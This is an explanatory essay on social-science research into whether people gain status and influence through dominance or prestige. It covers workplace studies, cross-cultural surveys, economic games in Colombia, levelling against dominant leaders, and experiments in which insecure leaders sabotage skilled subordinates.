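Because disagreeableness is a trait and dominance is a strategy, a null result for disagreeableness does not mean that dominance fails. In Study 2, Anderson and colleagues therefore also asked how people behaved at work. Participants and their co-workers rated four kinds of behaviour. Aggressive behaviour meant intimidating others, communal behaviour meant being generous and caring about others' well-being, and competent behaviour meant being highly effective at the job. Political behaviour meant using persuasion and connections, for instance by building alliances with influential people, and did not have to involve deceit.

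| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | With extraversion at university | With disagreeableness at university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Political | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Communal | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

All four kinds of behaviour were associated with more power, and extraverts did more of each. Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less generous. Anderson and colleagues estimate that aggression raised disagreeable people's power by 0.11 and lack of generosity lowered it by 0.16, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

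These estimates imply that aggression has a stronger link with power than its correlation of 0.21 suggests. A disagreeable person is only slightly more aggressive than average (0.22), so for that small difference to add 0.11 to their power, aggression must have a link with power of about 0.11/0.22, or 0.5, among equally generous people. By the same reasoning, generosity has a link of about 0.16/0.23, or 0.7, among equally aggressive people. The simple correlations are lower because aggressive people tend to be less generous, so people who gain power from one behaviour usually lose some by showing less of the other.

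Becoming one standard deviation more intimidating would move someone from the middle of the range to about the top sixth. On these figures, they would gain 0.5 standard deviations of power if they stayed as generous as before, but nothing if they also became about three-quarters of a standard deviation less generous. A hard negotiator who looks after colleagues could therefore do very well, while someone who is hard on everybody would gain no power from it.

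This calculation assumes that the behaviours cause power, but Study 2 cannot establish that because Anderson and colleagues measured both at the same time. A promotion may make people more intimidating, since they can now punish others. It may also make them seem more competent, as rising in rank did for the students in Redhead's groups. Participants also supplied the addresses of the co-workers who rated them, and a bully is unlikely to nominate a victim, which would hide some aggression and make its link with power harder to interpret.

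### Good students and useful colleagues

Study 1 also tested whether able students gained more power, using university grades for the 317 people whose records were available. Students with better grades had, if anything, slightly less power later on (coefficient −0.10, range −0.21 to 0.01).

This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.45 between competent behaviour and power in Study 2. The results differ partly because grades measure only some of what makes a person good at a job. Anderson and colleagues also point out that their participants had all attended selective universities, where most students are able, and that a narrow range of ability makes any link with power harder to see. But a narrow range can only shrink a positive correlation towards zero, not make it negative, so the slightly negative result is either chance or a sign that good students chose different careers.

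Different careers are a plausible explanation because the study measured power, which is narrower than success. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who earns a good salary in a respected profession but has little say in how the firm is run. Similarly, a gifted student who becomes a research chemist may have every colleague's respect but manage no one. The result for grades is therefore weak evidence about whether ability brings prestige, but it does suggest that ability alone does not put people in charge, which fits the modest correlation between intelligence and leadership in earlier research.

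The figure for competent behaviour has the opposite weakness. It measures usefulness on the job much more directly, but it relies on the opinions of the person and their colleagues, who also rated the person's power and may overrate the ability of anyone in charge. The real link between usefulness and power at work probably lies between these two results, but neither study shows where.

### Competence, virtue and micropolitics

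Grosz, van Aert and Back (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of the associations of personality, intelligence, and physical size*, pooled over 100 years of research on which qualities bring status. They compared four possible paths to status in face-to-face groups, using 1,064 correlations from 276 samples with 56,153 people in all.

If the dominance path leads to status, large and aggressive people should do well, and if the competence path does, intelligent people should. The virtue path separates out a part of prestige that researchers often combine with skill. *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status* describes this path as gaining status by behaving better than the group's norms require. On the micropolitics path, people gain status by making themselves look more competent or virtuous, for example by being assertive and outgoing or by adjusting their behaviour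 to the impression it makes (psychologists call this self-monitoring).

Grosz and colleagues found that the evidence largely fitted the micropolitics path, tentatively fitted the competence and virtue paths, and only partly fitted the dominance path. Spektrum der Wissenschaft's account of the review, *Reality or appearance?* (2024), reports that altruism had the strongest link with status of all the characteristics studied. It also reports that tall people had slightly more influence than short ones, and that people who asserted themselves ruthlessly were less popular and less respected, while self-confident people did well.

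That last contrast helps to explain why researchers disagree about dominance, since some dominance questionnaires mostly measure confidence and others ruthlessness. The findings depend just as much on which outcome is measured. The review covered respect, influence, popularity and who emerged as leader, and a threat can plausibly increase influence while reducing respect and popularity. In the moon experiment, similarly, dominance was associated with influence but not with being liked. Grosz and colleagues therefore recommend that future studies measure these outcomes separately. They also tested whether the links changed with how long people had known each other, but the results were mixed, so it remains unclear from the meta-analysis whether the effects of dominance fade over time.

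Extraverts who succeed by the micropolitics path may do so partly because their manner is useful in itself. A manager has to speak up, persuade people, run meetings and keep in touch with other departments, and someone who enjoys these things may do them better. Research on overconfidence shows that people can also sometimes gain status by faking competence. In the study of graduates, co-workers and participants rated extraverts as more competent and more generous. Either extraverts contributed more or they were better at getting their contributions noticed. Researchers can't tell which from a correlation between personality and status. They would need an independent measure of what each person contributed, like the quiz scores in the Cornish clubs.

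All these analyses treat each quality separately, although everyone has some of each. *How virtue, competence, and dominance conjointly shape status attainment* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2024) looked at combinations. The researchers used a statistical technique to group people with similar profiles, first in survey data from 537 people and then in a sample of 988 full-time American workers. Both samples contained seven profiles of virtue, competence and dominance. The people with the highest status were high in virtue and competence but low in dominance.

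People high in all three did not have the highest status, so dominance does not simply add to a person's other advantages. On this evidence, a person whom colleagues already regard as able and decent does better without it. This is hard to reconcile with the moon experiment, where dominance brought as much perceived influence to prestigious members as to others, and with the estimate that aggression helps people who remain generous. Part of the difference may be that colleagues have had time to get to know one another far better than strangers do. Some of it may also be that the surveys measured status, while the moon experiment and the study of graduates measured influence and power. A domineering but able manager may win more arguments than a gentle one and still have a worse reputation.

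### What works for people who want influence

In these studies, power at work correlated more strongly with competence (0.45) and political behaviour (0.49), such as building connections, than with aggression (0.21). People can therefore mostly gain influence without intimidating anyone. But competence and political behaviour are separate, so a sociable colleague of average ability may overtake an engineer who solves the hardest problems and never speaks to anyone outside the team.

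Early influence is also easier to get by confidence than by skill, because skill takes time to notice. The advantage lasts because rank helps people gain prestige. For example, two equally able people might join a new team, and one might speak first and take charge of the schedule. The others would start bringing that person their questions, giving him or her more chances to show knowledge. By the end of the project, the team would respect that person more and correctly say that he or she had contributed more. A researcher who arrived at that point would conclude that the team had rewarded ability.

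The samples probably make coercion look less rewarding than it is elsewhere. Nearly all the participants were students or graduates in groups where knowledge mattered, and graduates can usually find another job if a boss threatens them. None of these studies included people who cannot leave so easily, such as farm labourers who owe their employer money or prisoners who share a cell.

Anderson and colleagues ask why so many people believe that nice people finish last if disagreeableness makes no difference. They mention that power can make people behave badly, so some unpleasant bosses may have been pleasant before their promotion. Another possible reason is that many employees will have had a nasty boss even if nastiness doesn't help people get promoted. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 200 of them nasty, and one in ten of each kind becomes a boss. The firm then has 20 nasty bosses and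 80 decent ones. An employee who has worked for five of these bosses has about a two-in-three chance of having had at least one nasty one, and will probably remember it.

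## Whether coercion is a separate route to status

People may defer to someone they fear for reasons other than fear. A large man may protect the neighbours he frightens, and a harsh manager may make idle colleagues do their share of the work. If people defer in return for such benefits, dominance is just another way of being useful. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss tested this possibility in *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* and concluded that people grant status mainly in return for benefits, and that being able or willing to harm others adds very little to a person's status.

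### Ratings from 14 countries

Questionnaires on dominance and prestige usually mix what a person can do with what that person is willing to do. A gentle boxer, for example, can hurt people but doesn't want to. Durkee and colleagues therefore measured the ability to benefit others, the willingness to benefit them, the ability to harm them and the willingness to harm them separately. The competence account predicts that the ability and willingness to benefit others matter most for status, while the conflict account predicts that the ability and willingness to harm them do. The two-strategy model predicts that each of the four makes its own contribution.

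The researchers started with an existing survey of 2,751 people, mostly students, in 14 countries including Brazil, China, Eritrea and Estonia. Respondents had rated, from −4 to +4, how much each of 240 traits, actions and events would raise or lower a man's or a woman's "status and reputation" among peers. The items included "being physically strong", "doing work for charity" and "being mean or nasty to others". A separate group of 425 Americans then rated the same 240 items, with each person judging only one of the four qualities. For example, some estimated how likely a physically strong man would be to sacrifice his own welfare for others, while some estimated how likely he would be to use intimidation to get what he wanted.

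The analysis compared items rather than people, and tested which of four qualities best predicted an item's effect on status: the ability to benefit others, the willingness to benefit them, the ability to inflict harm, and the willingness to inflict it. Each quality, taken alone, was associated with higher status. When all four were in the same statistical model, the ability and the willingness to benefit others both had clear effects for both sexes, with coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to inflict harm slightly raised men's status (0.11), but harm had no other clear effect.

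The four ratings together accounted for more than 80% of the differences in how items affected status, but such a close fit is a reason for caution. To measure the ability to benefit others, the researchers asked whether a person with the trait was likely to be an asset or a liability to those around them. Asking this and asking whether the trait improves someone's reputation are both close to asking whether the trait is a good one, so the two questions would get similar answers regardless of what status depends on.

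### Four ratings that rise together

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, also objected that several of the four ratings correlated with each other at 0.80 or more. When two predictors nearly always rise together, the data contain little information about which of them matters.

Suppose a trait's effect on status depends only on how able and willing to harm others it makes a person seem, and that researchers have ratings for three traits.

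| Trait | Ability to harm | Willingness to harm | Effect on status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loud | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hot-tempered | 3 | 4 | 7 |

These numbers fit perfectly if each point of ability adds 1 to status and each point of willingness also adds 1. But changing one rating by one point would change the conclusion. If the raters had given "hot-tempered" an effect of 6 instead of 7, the numbers would fit only if each point of ability added 2 and willingness added nothing. If they had given it 8, willingness would add 2 and ability nothing. The two effects add up to 2 in every case, so the researchers could trust the total but not how it was split between ability and willingness.

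Cheng and colleagues therefore combined the two benefit ratings into one score and the two harm ratings into another, and ran the analysis again.

| Rating | Effect on men's status | Effect on women's status |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to benefit | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to benefit | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Ability to harm | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Willingness to harm | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Benefit, combined | 0.78 | 0.87 |
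| Harm, combined | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The first four rows come from the original model and the last two from the new one. In the new model, harm clearly raised men's status, with a plausible range from 0.11 to 0.24. Cheng and colleagues wrote that this overturned the original conclusion. For women, the range still included zero.

The new analysis changes the results less than the letter suggests. For men, the two harm effects in the original model add up to 0.17, and the combined effect in the new model is 0.18. For women, the figures are 0.05 and 0.04. As in the example, the original model estimated the total reliably but not how it was split between the two effects. In both models, benefit mattered more than four times as much as harm for men, and the gap was even wider for women.

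Cheng and colleagues also ran the model with only two ratings, ability to harm and ability to help, and the effect of harm rose to 0.26 for men and 0.14 for women. This result is harder to trust because the ratings rise together, so the estimate for ability to harm may include some of the effect of willingness to help, which this model leaves out.

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2021) stood by their conclusion in *Reply to Cheng et al*. In a longer reply, *Status foundations*, they dealt with the overlap between the ratings in several ways and again found that benefits mattered more than harm. Cheng and colleagues also found benefits more important, but the two sides disagree about what a small effect of harm means. Under a strict competence account, harm should add nothing, yet its effect for men was 0.18. That is still much smaller than it should have been if dominance were roughly as effective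 as prestige, as it was in the moon experiment.

Some other evidence fits this difference between men and women. Chen Zeng and colleagues report that in the moon experiment, women tended to dislike dominant women (a correlation of −0.24), while men did not dislike dominant men (0.08). Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, who until recently lived by hunting and gathering, dominance also helped men become leaders more than it helped women. This may be because many societies expect women to be warm and men to be forceful, and penalise women who don't conform.

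### Opinions about status and status itself

Even a perfect analysis of the 14-nation survey could show only what people believe about status. Respondents estimated what would happen to the reputation of an imaginary man or woman, rather than reporting on someone they knew. Such estimates can be wrong, as they were for the married couples who thought an accommodating style would bring them influence.

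The survey's wording also favours prestige. Chen Zeng and colleagues describe follow-up studies in which the survey's phrase for status mostly made people think of prestige. Some translations made this worse by using a word for "reputation", or even "prestige" itself. Most people would say that threatening classmates doesn't improve a boy's reputation, though he may still choose the game everyone plays at every break.

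This criticism has a limit, because respect is other people's good opinion. If people everywhere say they think less of someone who intimidates others, that is direct evidence that intimidation does not earn respect. The survey is much weaker evidence about whether intimidation gets people what they want.

Research among the Tsimane of Bolivia found that physically formidable men were more likely to win fights, had more supporters and more often got their way in disputes, but other villagers did not respect them more. Chen Zeng and colleagues argue that these men must therefore have gained influence by some means other than respect. The finding is some of the best evidence for a separate route, because if neighbours had deferred to strong men only for their usefulness, they should have respected them more as well. However, the research covers only one society, and some supporters may have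 backed these men for protection.

The two sides also disagree about how closely the capacity to help others is linked to the capacity to harm them. In the survey the two rose together, but in real groups dominance and prestige scores are nearly unrelated. Chen Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey measured beliefs that don't match real groups. Durkee and colleagues reply that the questionnaires used in real groups may hide a real overlap, because they contain items chosen to keep dominance and prestige apart. Both points are fair. A trait like physical strength can be used to help or to harm, whereas the dominance questionnaire mostly covers fear and aggressive tactics, which don't help others.

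### Gifts, thefts and punishments in Colombia

In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) studied how people treat neighbours they see as dominant by having 496 adults in four rural Colombian communities play games for real money. One community lived mainly by fishing on the coast, one by gardening and wage labour in the lowland rainforest, one by growing coffee and sugarcane in the highlands, and one largely by working for flower companies on the high plateau near the capital.

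Each participant sat in private in front of photographs of all the adults in the community and played three games.

- In the giving game, participants received between 20,000 and 30,000 pesos in 1,000-peso coins. They could keep the coins or place them on other people's photographs.
- In the taking game, a coin already lay on every photograph, usually worth 500 pesos. Participants could leave each coin for its owner or take it for themselves.
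- In the punishing game, participants received 15,000 pesos. For every 1,000 pesos they gave up, they could take 4,000 away from a person of their choice.

The total at stake averaged about 45 US dollars, or two days' pay at the minimum wage. The researchers paid out the result of every decision but did not reveal who had made it. Participants also put tokens on the photographs of people they considered especially respectable, contemptible, dominant or passive, and of people they trusted, distrusted, liked or feared.

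People gave more to those they respected, were more likely to like and trust them, and were less likely to take from them or punish them. The results for dominance were mixed. In three of the four communities, people were somewhat more likely to name those they saw as dominant as friends, to like and trust them, and to give them money, though these links were much weaker than for prestige. But people were also more likely to fear, distrust and punish those they saw as dominant and, except in the coastal community, to take their coins. Overall, neighbours' decisions left people with a reputation for prestige with more money and those with a reputation for dominance with less.

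Dominant people received both gifts and punishment, but these may have come from different neighbours. Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people often have authority in local matters, which makes them worth befriending, and that they keep a small circle of allies through generosity. In the same three communities, dominant people were slightly more likely to give to those who called them dominant, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.16. For prestige, the equivalent correlations were 0.40 to 0.65 across all four communities.

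However, an anonymous gift cannot win an ally, so generosity in the game can only be a sign of how people behave in daily life. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Dominant people are probably well known, and a familiar face may attract more tokens of every kind. That could explain why dominant people had more friends and more enemies, but not why prestigious people had more friends and fewer enemies.

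The evidence on punishment is based on few cases. By Redhead and colleagues' counts, participants took a coin in about 57% of the possible pairings and gave one in about 6%, but punished in fewer than 1%. The highland community, the only one where dominance brought no friends or gifts, had just 45 participants and 17 cases of punishment, so its results could easily be due to chance.

Secrecy also limits what we can learn from the games about coercion. A threat works because the person who makes it can find out who disobeyed, and in these games nobody could. The games therefore measured how people treat dominant neighbours when they have nothing to fear from them. The results are good evidence that many people resent dominance, but the same villagers may well give way to those neighbours when others can see their choices. Contrary to the stereotype, people with a reputation for dominance earned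 no more than others from their own decisions, so they were no greedier when nobody was watching.

### How followers cut leaders down

Anthropologists use the term levelling for what group members do, alone or together, to curb someone who tries to dominate them. The mildest forms are criticism and ridicule. Stronger forms are disobedience, desertion and removal from office, and the most extreme is killing the offender. The anthropologist Boehm examined 48 small-scale societies and found that people had acted together to get rid of an overly dominant leader in 80% of cases.

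Other primates form alliances against bullies too, but Cheng writes that human alliances are larger, last longer and work better. Language allows people to plan an attack without the target knowing. Weapons matter even more, because a poisoned arrow makes the strongest man in the camp nearly as vulnerable as the weakest. Chen Zeng and colleagues add that hunter-gatherers can often leave, because they marry outside their group and exchange gifts with people in other camps who will take them in. Durkee and colleagues cite an estimate that a male's rank predicts his number of offspring about 15 times more strongly in other primates than in traditional human societies. They attribute the difference partly to levelling and partly to humans forming lasting couples.

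Levelling is risky for whoever starts it. Suppose two followers must act together to remove a leader, each gains 10 points if they succeed, and a follower who acts alone loses 30. If p is the chance that the other joins in, acting is worthwhile only if 10p − 30(1 − p) is above zero, so p has to be more than 0.75. If three followers must all act and they decide independently, each has to be about 87% sure of each of the others. Many people can therefore want a leader gone while nobody acts. Gossip helps because complaining is less risky than challenging the leader and shows who else is unhappy.

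Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, tested how this works in three studies with 1,246 people. In the first, 352 students at a Dutch university split into 58 groups and acted out a dispute at an advertising firm. One student in each group played a managing partner who needed the others' votes for a merger. The researchers gave this part to students who scored high on either the dominance or the prestige motive but not both. In the secret vote, managing partners faced about a third of a vote more against the merger for each extra point of dominance motive on a seven-point scale. The dominance questionnaire mostly measures a desire for authority, so these leaders may have been bossy rather than frightening.

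In the second study, 400 online workers read a message from a supposed team leader called Anton, who either threatened to throw people off the project for sloppy work or offered to help them improve it. Workers who read the threat wanted a new leader much more, rating their wish at 4.25 out of 7, compared with 2.00 for those who read the offer. But some of this gap may come from messages that supposed teammates sent before the rating. In the threatening version a teammate complained about Anton's attitude, and in the friendly version a teammate said the group would help each other out. Workers had rated their trust in Anton before those messages arrived, and that gap was smaller, at 4.05 after the threat and 4.99 after the offer.

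The third study avoided this problem by letting real people talk to each other. The researchers paired 494 online workers, described a leader to each pair, and said that he would sometimes decide how to divide a common fund. The two then had five minutes to chat before choosing whether to accept the leader, reject him, write to him or leave for another group. The leader would be removed only if both rejected him. If only one did, he would learn who it was.

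Both members rejected the leader in 27 of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, and in none of the 118 pairs with a prestigious one. In the chats before these votes, participants complained more and expressed more distrust when the leader was dominant. They distrusted dominant leaders because they doubted the leaders' honesty and goodwill. They also rated dominant leaders as less able, but that did not explain the distrust.

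In 86 of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, however, neither person voted against him. These two-thirds of the pairs accepted or avoided a leader they seemed to have good reason to dislike, although Ronay and colleagues emphasise how many people took the risk of opposing him. He had not yet done anything to them, so the study cannot show whether they would have rebelled after a few unfair divisions or become too frightened to try.

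Prestigious people provoke much less resistance than dominant people. According to Cheng, when groups do act against them, it is usually because their reputation seems undeserved or they want to turn respect into wealth. In many foraging societies, people respect a successful hunter but limit what he can gain from that respect. He has no right to decide who gets the meat, and his family gets no larger share.

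### When groups accept or choose a dominant leader

*Status foundations* draws a distinction that helps explain why people sometimes vote for dominance even if they generally resent it. Pure cost infliction means harming others for one's own gain, as when a boy takes a classmate's lunch money. Benefit generation via cost infliction means using the capacity to harm in a way that helps others, as when the same boy chases off older children who bother the class. Durkee and colleagues argue that studies of dominance often mix the two, and that people grant status only for the second.

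Suppose ten families share an irrigation canal, and each loses five sacks of grain a year because others take water out of turn. A man whom everyone fears could make them all take turns. If he asks each family for two sacks a year in return, every family gains three, and all of them may want him in charge even though they fear him. If he raises his demand to six sacks, every family would be better off without an enforcer, and he stays in charge only because they fear him.

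*Dominance meets competence* (2026), a review article, uses cases like the first to build a general theory in which competence is the only route to leadership. In this theory, followers judge whether a forceful person would be useful to them in their circumstances. The article lists three situations in which they often decide that such a person would be: when the group has to settle or prevent quarrels among its members, has resources to secure and defend, or faces a threat from outside.

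Research on voters and followers gives this some support. *Rebels with a cause*, a paper on how breaking norms affects a person's influence, cites several studies in which people preferred dominant leaders or allies more when their group was competing with another, and research linking the same preference to economic uncertainty. The preference is easy to explain during competition, because a leader who frightens rivals protects the group. It is harder to explain during economic uncertainty, because intimidation doesn't end a recession. Perhaps people who feel that events are out of control want someone who seems decisive, or perhaps they expect to have to compete harder for jobs and money. In either case, followers may be wrong about what such a leader can do for them, and may grant leadership in return for benefits they never receive.

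The capacity to harm can also seem useful before anyone has used it. Durkee and colleagues cite a study in which people thought physically strong men deserved higher status because they expected these men to handle conflict well, inside the group and with outsiders. The belief that strong men make good leaders explained the link between strength and status.

Other dominant leaders keep their position because followers cannot remove them. An employee may have no vote on who runs the department, and removing a manager through formal complaints can take months. Redhead and colleagues point out that levelling becomes slow, difficult or impossible when a dominant person has institutional power. Institutions protect people who hold a formal position and dominate within its rules, but they can weaken the dominance of people without one. Courts and police punish the violence and extortion on which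 a village strongman relies, so Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to be more rewarding where the state is absent.

A leader can also offer benefits to some people and only harm to others. Members of a criminal gang may gladly follow a violent boss who makes them rich and keeps rivals away, while the shopkeepers who pay the gang for "protection" only avoid damage to their shops. Durkee and colleagues accept that harming people without offering them benefits may work better when an alliance does it to outsiders than when one person does it alone. The gang members defer to the boss for benefits and the shopkeepers defer out of fear, so whether coercion brought the boss status depends on whose deference a researcher counts.

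### The case for a separate route

Chen Zeng and colleagues argue that people can give way to a dominant person without seeing any benefit in that person. Much of their evidence comes from early childhood. Infants aged six to ten months expect larger characters to get their way over smaller ones. Before their first birthday, they expect that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A will dominate C. Two-year-olds form stable hierarchies in which the winner of a quarrel is predictable. This is good evidence that people have a basic understanding of dominance, probably inherited from ancestors they share with other apes. But recognising who would win a fight is different from granting that person influence as an adult, and Chen Zeng and colleagues report that dominance matters less from middle childhood on, as children learn their community's norms.

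The evidence from adults concerns influence more directly. The study that found both strategies effective for keeping rank followed more than 350 MBA students in teams of five or six. Members whom others rated as dominant at the start had more influence a month later, even after accounting for their initial influence, although a month is too short to show that dominance lasts. In a survey of ethnographic records, coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of traditional societies. Many leaders could therefore coerce people, though some may have gained that power only after becoming leaders.

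If natural selection shaped a psychology of dominance, dominance should have helped men have more surviving children. Chen Zeng and colleagues also tested this, by reanalysing data from 46 studies in 33 non-industrial societies. Physical formidability, their proxy for dominance, had an effect of 0.18 on a man's number of surviving children, and hunting ability, their proxy for prestige, had an effect of 0.30. On this scale, small effects are almost the same as correlations. Both estimates were imprecise but clearly above zero.

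These figures do not show that coercion leads to more children. Too few studies had measured both strength and hunting ability, so Chen Zeng and colleagues estimated the effect of each without controlling for the other. Strong men may have more children because they hunt better. If strength and hunting ability correlated at about 0.6, the effect of hunting (0.30) would account for the whole effect of strength (0.18), because 0.6 × 0.30 is 0.18. The true correlation may be lower, which would leave some effect of strength unexplained, but strong men could also have more children because they clear more land or protect their families better.

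Studies with closer measures have mixed results. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a summary of long-term research in Bolivia, reports that dominant men and prestigious men both had more affairs and, for their age, more children within marriage. Only the prestigious men's children were more likely to survive. Among the Chabu, feared men had married more often but did not necessarily have more surviving children. Dominance may therefore help men find partners, while prestige may also help their children survive, perhaps because neighbours are more willing to support the family of a man they respect.

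### Observations that would separate the two views

The theory that people defer only for benefits becomes impossible to disprove if sparing someone a beating counts as a benefit, because every successful threat then provides one. To test the theory, researchers have to compare a follower's situation with what it would be without the feared person. By that standard, the canal enforcer who takes two sacks leaves followers better off, but the one who takes six does not. Both theories predict that people will put up with the first enforcer, so only cases like the second can distinguish between them.

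| Observation | If people defer only for benefits | If coercion is a separate route |
|---|---|---|
| A feared person starts to cost the group more than he or she contributes | Deference ends | Deference continues while the threat is believable |
| People decide in secret instead of in public | They treat the feared person much the same | They defer less in secret |
| The war or crisis that made the person useful ends | Support falls | Deference continues while the person can still punish |
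| The person loses the power to punish but keeps every useful skill | Deference continues | Deference falls |

Everyday examples of the right-hand column include people handing their wallets to robbers and shopkeepers paying gangs they would love to see in prison. The single-route view therefore cannot explain everything people give up under threat. Its defenders can answer that nobody regards a robber as a leader, and that *Dominance meets competence* is mainly about whom groups select to lead them. Much of the disagreement is then about what counts as status. The evidence favours Durkee and colleagues if status means respect, but the Tsimane results favour Chen Zeng and colleagues if it means getting one's way, at least where people cannot easily leave or band together.

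It is still unclear whether coercion is a separate route to influence inside lasting groups, but a change to the Colombian games could help settle the question. Researchers could run the giving game twice, once in secret and once with everybody's decisions read out to the whole village. People would probably give more to everyone in public, to look generous. But if gifts to dominant neighbours rose more than gifts to prestigious ones, the most likely reason would be fear.

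## What people do with rank once they have it

People who gain rank by being useful have to stay useful as long as others are free to stop deferring to them. A formal position can remove that pressure, because employees who have lost respect for a manager may still need the manager's approval for a raise.

### From earned respect to control

Respected people are often given positions of authority. *On the Road to Power* (2025) reports that people are more willing to give control over valued resources to someone who shows benevolence and integrity. Maner points out that those who gain respect may then be able to use power to dominate others. Their character doesn't have to change at first. A group that puts its most helpful member in charge of the budget also gives that member a way to punish people.

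This can weaken the reason to be helpful. Suppose an engineer called Priya spends 5 hours a month advising her colleague Tom, which saves him 10 hours. In return, he will do up to 10 hours of favours for her. If she stopped advising him, she would save 5 hours but lose 10 hours of favours, so she continues.

The company then promotes Priya, who now decides whether Tom gets a bonus that he values as much as 30 hours of his time each month. He has only 20 hours to spare, and she can get all of them by threatening to withhold the bonus. Her advice no longer brings her anything extra, so she can stop giving it and still get twice as many favours as before.

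This changes if Tom can easily find another job. If leaving would be only as bad for him as losing 5 hours a month, the threat alone would get Priya at most 5 hours of favours, while the threat and the advice together would get her 15. By giving up the advice, she would again save 5 hours of her own time but lose 10 hours of favours. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* (2014) predicts more generally that leaders will use coercion more when followers cannot easily leave, because it lets them avoid providing benefits.

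The example assumes that Priya wants only favours. If she also wants Tom's respect, she has a reason to keep helping him whatever her office allows. How people use an office should therefore depend partly on why they wanted it.

### Leaders who might lose their position

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments on what people do with rank. Participants first answered questions about their dominance and prestige motives. As in similar questionnaires, the dominance items mainly measured a desire for authority.

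The experimenters then created three conditions:

- Secure leaders directed the group's task, evaluated the other members and decided how to divide the payment.
- Insecure leaders had the same powers, but the experimenters told them that roles could change during the session, depending on how everyone performed.
- In the control condition, all members had equal authority and equal pay.

Next, the experimenter mentioned in passing that one group member was especially good at the task. Giving that person an important role would help the group, but for an insecure leader, it could also strengthen a rival.

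In one experiment, the group had to build a puzzle, and the leader chose who would give instructions, who would build and who would hold the stopwatch. Insecure leaders with a strong dominance motive tended to give the skilled member the stopwatch. In another, the experimenter told the leader that too many people had turned up and asked whom to send away. Insecure leaders with a strong dominance motive tended to exclude the skilled member and keep someone the experimenter had described as inept. In a third, leaders received clues that would help the group and could share as many as they liked. Those who were insecure and had a strong dominance motive kept most of the best clues to themselves.

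People with an equally strong dominance motive did none of this when their position was secure or when everyone had equal authority. The sabotage also disappeared when the experimenters said the group was competing against another group. Leaders then saw the skilled member as less of a threat. Leaders with a strong prestige motive shared the clues and gave the skilled member an influential role even when they could lose their position.

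Maner and Mead note that in most cases leaders acted in line with the group's goals. Only leaders who wanted authority sabotaged the group, and only when they could lose that authority and the group had no outside rival.

In three later experiments, reported in *On keeping your enemies close*, Mead and Maner (2012) found the same pattern in a different kind of behaviour. Insecure, dominance-motivated leaders chose to work in the same room as a skilled subordinate, although the experimenters had said that separate rooms would improve the group's results. When asked to arrange two chairs at a workstation, these leaders placed them about 5 inches apart, compared with about 25 inches in the control condition. The more they worried that the subordinate would outperform them, the closer they sat.

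### Keeping subordinates apart

A leader also has reason to fear friendships between subordinates, since they usually have to act together to remove a leader. Case and Maner's *Divide and Conquer* (2014) examined this in four experiments with the same mix of secure, insecure and equal positions. In one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* (2015), undergraduates believed that they would lead a group in a verbal task and that a better score would win the group more prizes.

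Maner and Case describe what insecure leaders with a strong dominance motive did in each experiment:

1. They limited how many instant messages a skilled subordinate could exchange with the others, but let less skilled members communicate freely.
2. They put the skilled subordinate in a room alone, although the experimenters had told them that the group would do better working face to face.
3. They chose a way of working in which members would discuss only the task, over one in which members would get to know each other.
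4. They learned that people had a "red" or "blue" personality and got on best with their own colour, then gave the skilled subordinate a partner of the other colour.

The second experiment is the best evidence that these leaders would knowingly harm their group. In the third, the experimenters told leaders that both ways of working were equally effective, so the leaders' choice suggests only that they wanted to prevent friendships. Leaders with a strong prestige motive instead encouraged skilled members to form relationships with the rest of the group.

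In two further experiments by Case and Maner, leaders gave talented people the wrong jobs. One group included a student of English literature and creative writing with high test scores. Insecure, dominance-motivated leaders tended to assign this student a difficult maths task even though a verbal task was available. Kellogg Insight's *Understanding Your Leadership Style* explains that this kept the student from standing out too much.

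These results agree closely, but they all come from one research group that used much the same method each time. Maner and Case mostly report the direction of the effects and not their size, so their review does not show how many leaders would behave this way. Other researchers have found something similar in the workplace. *How Employee's Leadership Potential Leads to Leadership Ostracism Behavior* (2020) links employees' leadership potential to ostracism by their bosses and attributes this to envy. However, *When those who know do share* (2019) found that power did not make people share less information, and that having a group goal made them share more. This is compatible with Maner and Mead's finding that leaders withheld clues only when they wanted authority and could also lose it.

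The two motives are also easier to tell apart in the analysis than they would be in an office. The researchers estimated the effect of each motive separately, but the two correlated at 0.30 to 0.65 in these studies. A typical ambitious manager has both, and we can't tell from the experiments which would have more influence on the manager's behavior.

The experimenters put the leaders in charge for a single session, so none of them had earned the position by helping the group. The studies show how people with different motives treat talented subordinates, but they don't include anyone who gained rank by being useful and then stopped helping.

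### Leaders who want approval

Wanting respect can also make a leader less useful. In experiments that Maner and Case summarise, leaders with a strong prestige motive gave up their first choice and followed the group's opinion when subordinates would see the decision. They kept to their first choice when the decision was private, so the group had not persuaded them. Case, Bae and Maner later published research on this as *To Lead or to Be Liked* (2018). A head of department with a strong prestige motive might keep a popular but failing project going if everyone would know who cancelled it.

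*The precautious nature of prestige* (2021), which covers two pilot studies and five experiments with 1,667 people, found that prestige-oriented leaders were hypervigilant to subtle signs of disapproval when their relationships were at stake. This affected where they looked and how they perceived faces. Maner and Case suspect that such leaders also find it hard to criticise subordinates or lay people off, but they present this as a question for future research.

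People who want respect still care about their position, as an earlier experiment on risk shows. Participants could bet some or all of the $5 they had earned on their performance in a task, and the amount they bet would triple if they did well. Being put in charge made most people bet more, but it made people with a strong dominance or prestige motive bet less. In a second experiment, leaders with these motives were cautious only when they could lose their position. Both kinds of leader seem to protect their rank, but those who want respect avoid methods that would lose them the group's goodwill.

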